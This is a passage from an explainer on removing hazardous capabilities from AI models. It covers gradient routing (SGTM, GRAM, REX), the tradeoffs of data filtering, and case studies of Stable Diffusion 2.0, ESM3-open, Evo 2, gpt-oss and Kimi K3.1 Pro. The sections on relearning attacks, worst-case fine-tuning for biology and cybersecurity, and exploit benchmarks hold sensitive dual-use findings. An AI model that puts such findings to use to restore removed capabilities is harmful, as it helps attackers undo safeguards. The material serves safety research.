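where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient, and m is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. Suppose η is 0.1 and a Perl script produces a gradient of 0.3 for a reserved weight and 0.2 for an ordinary one. The reserved weight changes by −0.03 and the ordinary one stays as it was. SGTM has separate rules for three kinds of text:

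```
labelled as Perl:      use all weights, change only the reserved ones
labelled as harmless:  set the reserved weights to zero, change only the others
no label:              use all weights, change all weights
after training:        set the reserved weights to zero for good
```

Because the model uses all its weights to predict a Perl script, the reserved part can build on what the rest has learned about programming. Training on harmless text with the reserved weights set to zero prepares the rest of the model to work without them. Cloud and colleagues didn't include this step when they routed 20 words related to virology into a reserved part of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting that part raised the error on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on the biology papers it was meant to affect. A short round of fine-tuning repaired most of the general damage.

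Cloud and colleagues also masked gradients during backpropagation, which distorts the updates to earlier layers. SGTM calculates every gradient as usual, then discards the unwanted ones. According to *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on these methods, this does less damage, which allows masking in more layers.

### Why unlabelled target text mostly settles in the reserved part

The main advantage over filtering should appear when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues argue that the reserved part, once it has learned from labelled examples, also helps predict unlabelled ones, which leaves little error for the other weights to correct. They call this absorption.

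Suppose a model's output on Perl is r + s, where r is a reserved weight, s is an ordinary one and the correct output is 1. Labelled scripts have raised r to 0.9, while s is still 0. The error on an unlabelled script is then only 0.1. Both weights get the same gradient, so correcting this error raises each by 0.05. Deleting r leaves an output of 0.05. A filtered model has no reserved weight, so enough unlabelled scripts would raise s to 1.

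Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real language model when they routed only the word "California" to one number in the model's internal state. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text still teaches the rest of the model. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In the largest, with 64 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in each layer. They then left some of the Spanish unlabelled and calculated

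leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens.

The numerator of the leakage ratio comes from comparing the SGTM model with ordinary models trained on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the SGTM model predicted Spanish after the deletion about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.007. A filter's leakage is always 1, because the whole model learns from whatever the filter misses.

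Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest one tested was tiny. The researchers also chose the unlabelled stories at random. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, which the reserved part might absorb less well.

SGTM's advantage came with somewhat worse prediction of English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the fully trained SGTM model predicted English about as well as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

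### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article one label, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain biology. They compared SGTM with a narrow filter that removed only biology articles and a broad filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

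The table shows, in percent, how much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. A figure of 99 means the model does only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1% of the compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Broad filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
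| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filters have negative figures in the last column because the filtered models spent the compute they saved on more general text.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than filtering, because at any given error on retained text it had a higher error on biology. They found the same pattern when the target was military history and warfare. But this comparison uses filtered models from earlier in their training. Among the finished models, SGTM removed more biology than the narrow filter but did far more damage to neighbouring subjects, with a loss of 38%, compared with 7% for the filter. Some of that damage may be unavoidable, because medicine depends on biology.

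SGTM was about as durable as filtering. The researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the narrow filter, and 350 after SGTM or the broad filter. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as many as in the whole Wikipedia dataset, so the model was relearning much of the subject.

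SGTM's weaker general ability does not fully explain its durability. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when the models' general ability was about equal to SGTM's. SGTM relearned biology faster than the narrowly filtered model at first, but later the two relearned it at the same rate. Some of SGTM's biology knowledge was therefore probably easy to recover, while the rest had to be learned again.

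### Two models from one training run

A single training run with gradient routing gives a developer two models, the full model and a version with the target capability deleted. Vetted biosecurity researchers could use the full model while everyone else uses the reduced one. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each model.

Even before the deletion, however, the full model in the main Wikipedia experiment predicted biology only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute, presumably because so few weights could learn the subject. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the reserved part and let biology text change some of the shared weights. The figure before the deletion rose to 70%, but the figure afterwards also rose, from 1% to 12%. A developer who wants a more capable full model may have to accept a less thorough removal.

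Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several targets at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small removable module for each target to every MLP layer. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text about a target always updated that target's module, but updated the shared weights only half the time.

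Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering, with little loss of general ability. The removal resisted retraining on about 500,000 target tokens roughly as well as filtering did. The same retraining mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method called MaxEnt. These results don't show whether deleting Lisp harmed the model's ability in other programming languages, because the score for general ability combines all web text, papers and other code.

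The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and virology performance stayed the same when all four were on. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* suggests that a developer could also use such modules to monitor when the model uses dangerous knowledge.

Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler way to get several models from the same training budget. They trained one filtered model, then added a LoRA module for each target. This worked about as well as GRAM when every text had a label, so a developer with good labels may not need gradient routing. But the LoRA modules interfered with each other when used together and lost their advantage when half the labels were missing.

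In that test, which used models with 400 million parameters, the filtered and LoRA models predicted target text as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The equivalent figure was 60% for GRAM. Much of what a small model learns from virology papers is how to predict English, so the figure can be this high even after the subject is removed.

### Does it work in larger models?

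Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM performed much like filtering at every size. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but they still did better than smaller ones.

The evidence is weakest for the largest models. The team trained only one GRAM model at each of the two largest sizes, and changed how they combined gradients for the 5-billion-parameter one, which made its retained virology capability unexpectedly strong. They also measured prediction error instead of performance on tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the results as preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

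The method also has practical drawbacks. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model was a tenth as wide as the main MLP layer, so four modules added 40% to the MLP weights the developer has to store. Roland and colleagues expect that adding GRAM to a production system would take significant engineering work. They don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation.

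As with filtering, the developer has to name the targets before training. Training this way might still make it easier to unlearn a new target selectively later, if that target overlaps with an old one. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the share of training steps that used SGTM, from none to all, and found that SGTM also separated a model's internal representation of biology from those of other subjects.

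### Moving knowledge that a model already has

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to create a removable part in finished models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. REX has three steps.

1. In each layer, it copies the eight experts that the model uses much more for target text than for general text, and weakens the originals.
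2. It continues training so that target text changes only the copies and general text changes only the original experts. It also trains the router to send target text to the copies.
3. It deletes the copies and uses RMU to suppress what remains.

Jin and colleagues applied REX to three models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, much larger than those in the other studies. In Qwen3.5, deleting the copies lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, which left about two thirds of the original margin over guessing. Applying RMU then lowered it to 32.4%. When the researchers put the copies back, the score rose to 80.8%, so the copies contained much of the knowledge. But deleting them was not enough without RMU, probably because the knowledge was already spread across the model.

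They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material. The table shows WMDP biology scores before and after, in percent. "RMU alone" means the same RMU step applied to the original model.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 → 78.8 | 33.3 → 81.0 | 48.5 → 71.5 |
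| REX, copies deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| REX, copies deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the copies stay in place during fine-tuning and absorb much of what the model relearns. That result applies to a developer who fine-tunes the model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the reduced model doesn't have the copies, so the row above is a better guide to durability after release. Without the copies, benign fine-tuning reversed about 60% of the removal in Qwen3.5, compared with about 90% for RMU alone. REX therefore made the removal more durable but far from permanent, even against users who weren't trying to undo it.

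REX also lowered scores considerably on neighbouring subjects. Biology and health make up 15% of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in the score. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on these subjects after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone, while its scores on all other subjects differed by one point. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU scores less, but it cut Gemma 4's score on a school mathematics test from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later fine-tuning raised it to 69.9%.

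## What happened when developers removed capabilities from models they released?

Developers have mostly tried to keep capabilities out of the models they release by filtering training data, but they rarely publish enough to show whether it worked. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who reported filtering had described their methods, how much data they removed or how much the filter changed the model's capabilities. Five releases offer some evidence: an image generator, two biological models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

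### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and explicit images

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. To make it less able to draw explicit pictures, the company trained it from scratch on filtered web images. A classifier estimated the probability that each image was unsafe, and the company dropped every image that scored above 0.1.

The 0.1 threshold removed many harmless pictures. This was predictable, because even slight uncertainty in the classification of a beach photograph gives it a score above 0.1. When Stability AI announced version 2.1, two weeks after releasing version 2.0, it said that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Users also complained that the model no longer imitated particular artists well, but the filter may not have caused that, because version 2.0 also used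 a different text encoder.

The filter didn't remove the target completely either. Gandikota and colleagues, who developed ESD, tested version 2.0 on prompts known to produce nudity. It still generated some nudity, and more than a copy of version 1.4 that they had edited with ESD did.

Stability AI then partly reversed the filter. For version 2.1, it raised the threshold to 0.98, which excluded only images the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe, and trained the existing model for another 155,000 steps. The company reported better pictures of people. A developer can therefore repair some collateral damage from filtering without training a new model from scratch, but this was not a test of how quickly explicit imagery returns.

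Hobbyists later fine-tuned the 2.x models on pictures they chose, including explicit ones, but no one seems to have published how much training that took. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their finding covers open image models in general. Anyone who wanted explicit pictures could also keep using version 1.5, released a month earlier without the strict filter.

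### ESM3-open and Evo 2, which left out viruses

The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, and Evo 2, a DNA model, left some viral data out of training to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses. ESM3-open's training data omits a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2's omits the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but keeps those of viruses that infect bacteria.

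According to Maiwald and colleagues, ESM3-open's developers found that filtering made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins, so by that measure the removal was selective. However, an average over all viruses can hide large differences. In the largest filtered model that Maiwald and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation between predicted and measured effects fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. Retroviruses were the only family for which they could be confident that filtering had reduced this ability. If ESM3-open has a similar pattern, its filter may have done little to reduce the ability for some of the viruses that matter.

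Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that the developers had filtered out of its training data, and some abilities with potential for misuse improved. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. For example, a rise in score from 0.2 to 0.4 would be a full recovery if an unfiltered model scored 0.4, but only half of one if it scored 0.6. The experiment shows that users can improve some of the filtered model's abilities, but not how much of the filter's effect they can reverse.

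The best-controlled evidence comes from the smaller protein models described earlier, where retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80. Some of the researchers on that study work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable", and adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. That justification is weak for a model of proteins or DNA if the missing sequences are in public databases.

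### gpt-oss and the worst case

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight language models it released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own research as evidence that this filter was ineffective. Filtering worked much better for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend heavily on how a developer filters. Model cards often omit how much data was removed, which makes it hard to compare gpt-oss with those models.

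Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a capable attacker. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks related to creating biological threats, and the model could browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

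The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model from OpenAI. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level of biological capability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards.

This test measured how capable the model became, regardless of whether the ability had been hidden in the weights, learned from the new training or looked up online, whereas the relearning tests described earlier measured whether a removed capability had returned. OpenAI's measure is more useful for deciding on a release, since an attacker doesn't care where the ability comes from, but much less useful for judging the filter. Without an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss that had gone through the same fine-tuning, nobody can tell whether the filter made the attacker's work any harder.

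The estimate is also limited by the quality of OpenAI's attempt. Someone with better data or a better training method might get more capability from the same weights, and methods have improved since August 2025.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and exploit writing

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a harder task: removing a skill that overlaps with its model's main selling point. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an unusually capable coding model, on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows pretraining), including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

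As Moonshot increased this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an account of the launch, Maier (2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security tasks used in reinforcement learning and to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came along with broad coding data. That is hard to accept in full, because practising security tasks is fairly direct training in security.

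For the public release, Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeded if it made the program run code of its choosing within three attempts.

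Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the extra training would therefore have added 57.2 points. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

Even that sixth is uncertain, because the test may have been small. Moonshot also tested DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, which scored 85.7%. All four percentages could come from as few as 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If the test had 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by only two, which could easily be chance.

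### Why the cuts removed so little

Writing exploits takes many of the same abilities as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it, working out why an attempt failed and trying again. Moonshot kept the training that develops these abilities. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives percentage scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for both Kimi models.

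| Test | What it covers | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Multi-step coding work | 13 | 67 |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Security | 58 | 95 |
| Cyber Index | Security | 41 | 64 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work with business software | 58 | 73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 47 | 52 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59 | 61 |

Scores rose most on tests that require the model to carry out a series of actions. Scores on the security tests rose too, although Moonshot had filtered out the security material. This fits the argument by Barez and colleagues that a dangerous capability may consist largely of harmless parts. It would also explain why filtering had so much less effect here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the target was a body of facts.

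There are other possible reasons. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already finished pretraining, so the cuts could not affect what K3 had already learned about security. K3's score of 33.3% shows that it had learned a good deal. The filter may also have missed relevant material. The test may have understated the effect, because the hint and the source code gave the model some of the information it might have learned from the missing data. Separating these explanations would require further training runs, such as one that also filtered the pretraining data.

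A developer could remove general coding tasks too. That would probably weaken exploit writing much more, but it would also weaken the programming ability that people want the model for. This trade-off is expected given Proud and Fram's attempts to delete Perl without harming Bash. Unlike them, Moonshot had to make the choice for a commercial product, and it chose to protect general coding.

The reported comparison between the two versions covers only exploit writing, so it doesn't show what else the cuts removed. K3.1 Pro scores higher than K3 on every coding test in the table, but it might have scored higher still without the cuts. The related skill most at risk is defensive security, which Barez and colleagues expect to depend on the same knowledge, and ordinary programming tests would not reveal a loss there.

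### Moonshot's case for releasing the model anyway

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company doesn't claim to have made the model harmless, but it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If so, an attacker could already get a stronger model elsewhere, and the release adds little to the danger.

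Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders because more organisations could inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that rarely get a security review. The company wants such capabilities to spread gradually.

The argument from relative position leaves out that the developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users, but can't do this when the weights are on someone else's computer. An open model can therefore be weaker than a closed one and still be more useful to an attacker. A relative limit also rises with every new closed model, so it never sets a level of hacking ability that is too dangerous to release.

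Comparing K3.1 Pro with other open models is a better guide to what its release adds, and the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test but worse on the Cyber Index, where it scored 57% and K3.1 Pro scored 64%.

The argument about defenders is convincing in itself, since many organisations can't send their code to an outside company. But it is hard to reconcile with the cuts, because defenders who use the model to look for flaws need much of the ability that Moonshot tried to reduce. The cuts were small enough that both these defenders and attackers probably lost little.

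Two months earlier, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, responded to the same problem by planning a delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It planned to test and strengthen its safeguards in that time. A delay gives defenders a short head start but leaves the capability in place, and a user with the weights can try to undo any safeguards the developer adds.

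There seems to be no published test of whether fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on security material restores the missing ability. Fine-tuning could restore at most the 9.5 points that the cuts removed, so such a test would have little to measure. Attackers also have little reason to try it, because the released model already solves four in five of the tasks. Retraining a model with almost 3 trillion parameters would also take far more hardware than the experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion, so the low prices quoted for those experiments don't apply here.

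### Are open models capable enough for removal to matter?

Proud and Fram think open-weight models have not yet reached the thresholds at which removing a capability becomes critical. For hacking, official tests supported that view in July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released its weights. They used ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as a measure of how well a model develops a complete exploit from a given flaw. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

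The difference was greater on the hardest part of the task. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, whereas the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The agencies tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them switched on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits during the evaluation.

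Three months later, Moonshot's in-house figure had risen from 33.3% to 81.0%. AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a multi-step attack. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger security measures. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, and Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

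These results support Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models, but they also show that the delay is short. In July, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its later results suggest the gap has broadly held. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5, which is within the July range. If Moonshot's cuts had seriously weakened the model, it should have fallen further behind.

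Whether K3.1 Pro has crossed a critical threshold depends on where the threshold is set, and success on a simulated network doesn't establish that it would succeed against a defended company. But Proud and Fram's view is much harder to defend for hacking than it would have been in July. There is less evidence for biology, because K3.1 Pro's published security results aren't relevant to it and OpenAI's worst-case test is more than a year old and concerns a much weaker model.

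If Proud and Fram are right about the models available today, timing also matters. Kimi went from producing no full exploits of Chrome's engine in one release to matching a leading closed model in the next. A developer can apply a removal method only before releasing the weights, so the method has to be ready before testers find that a model needs it.
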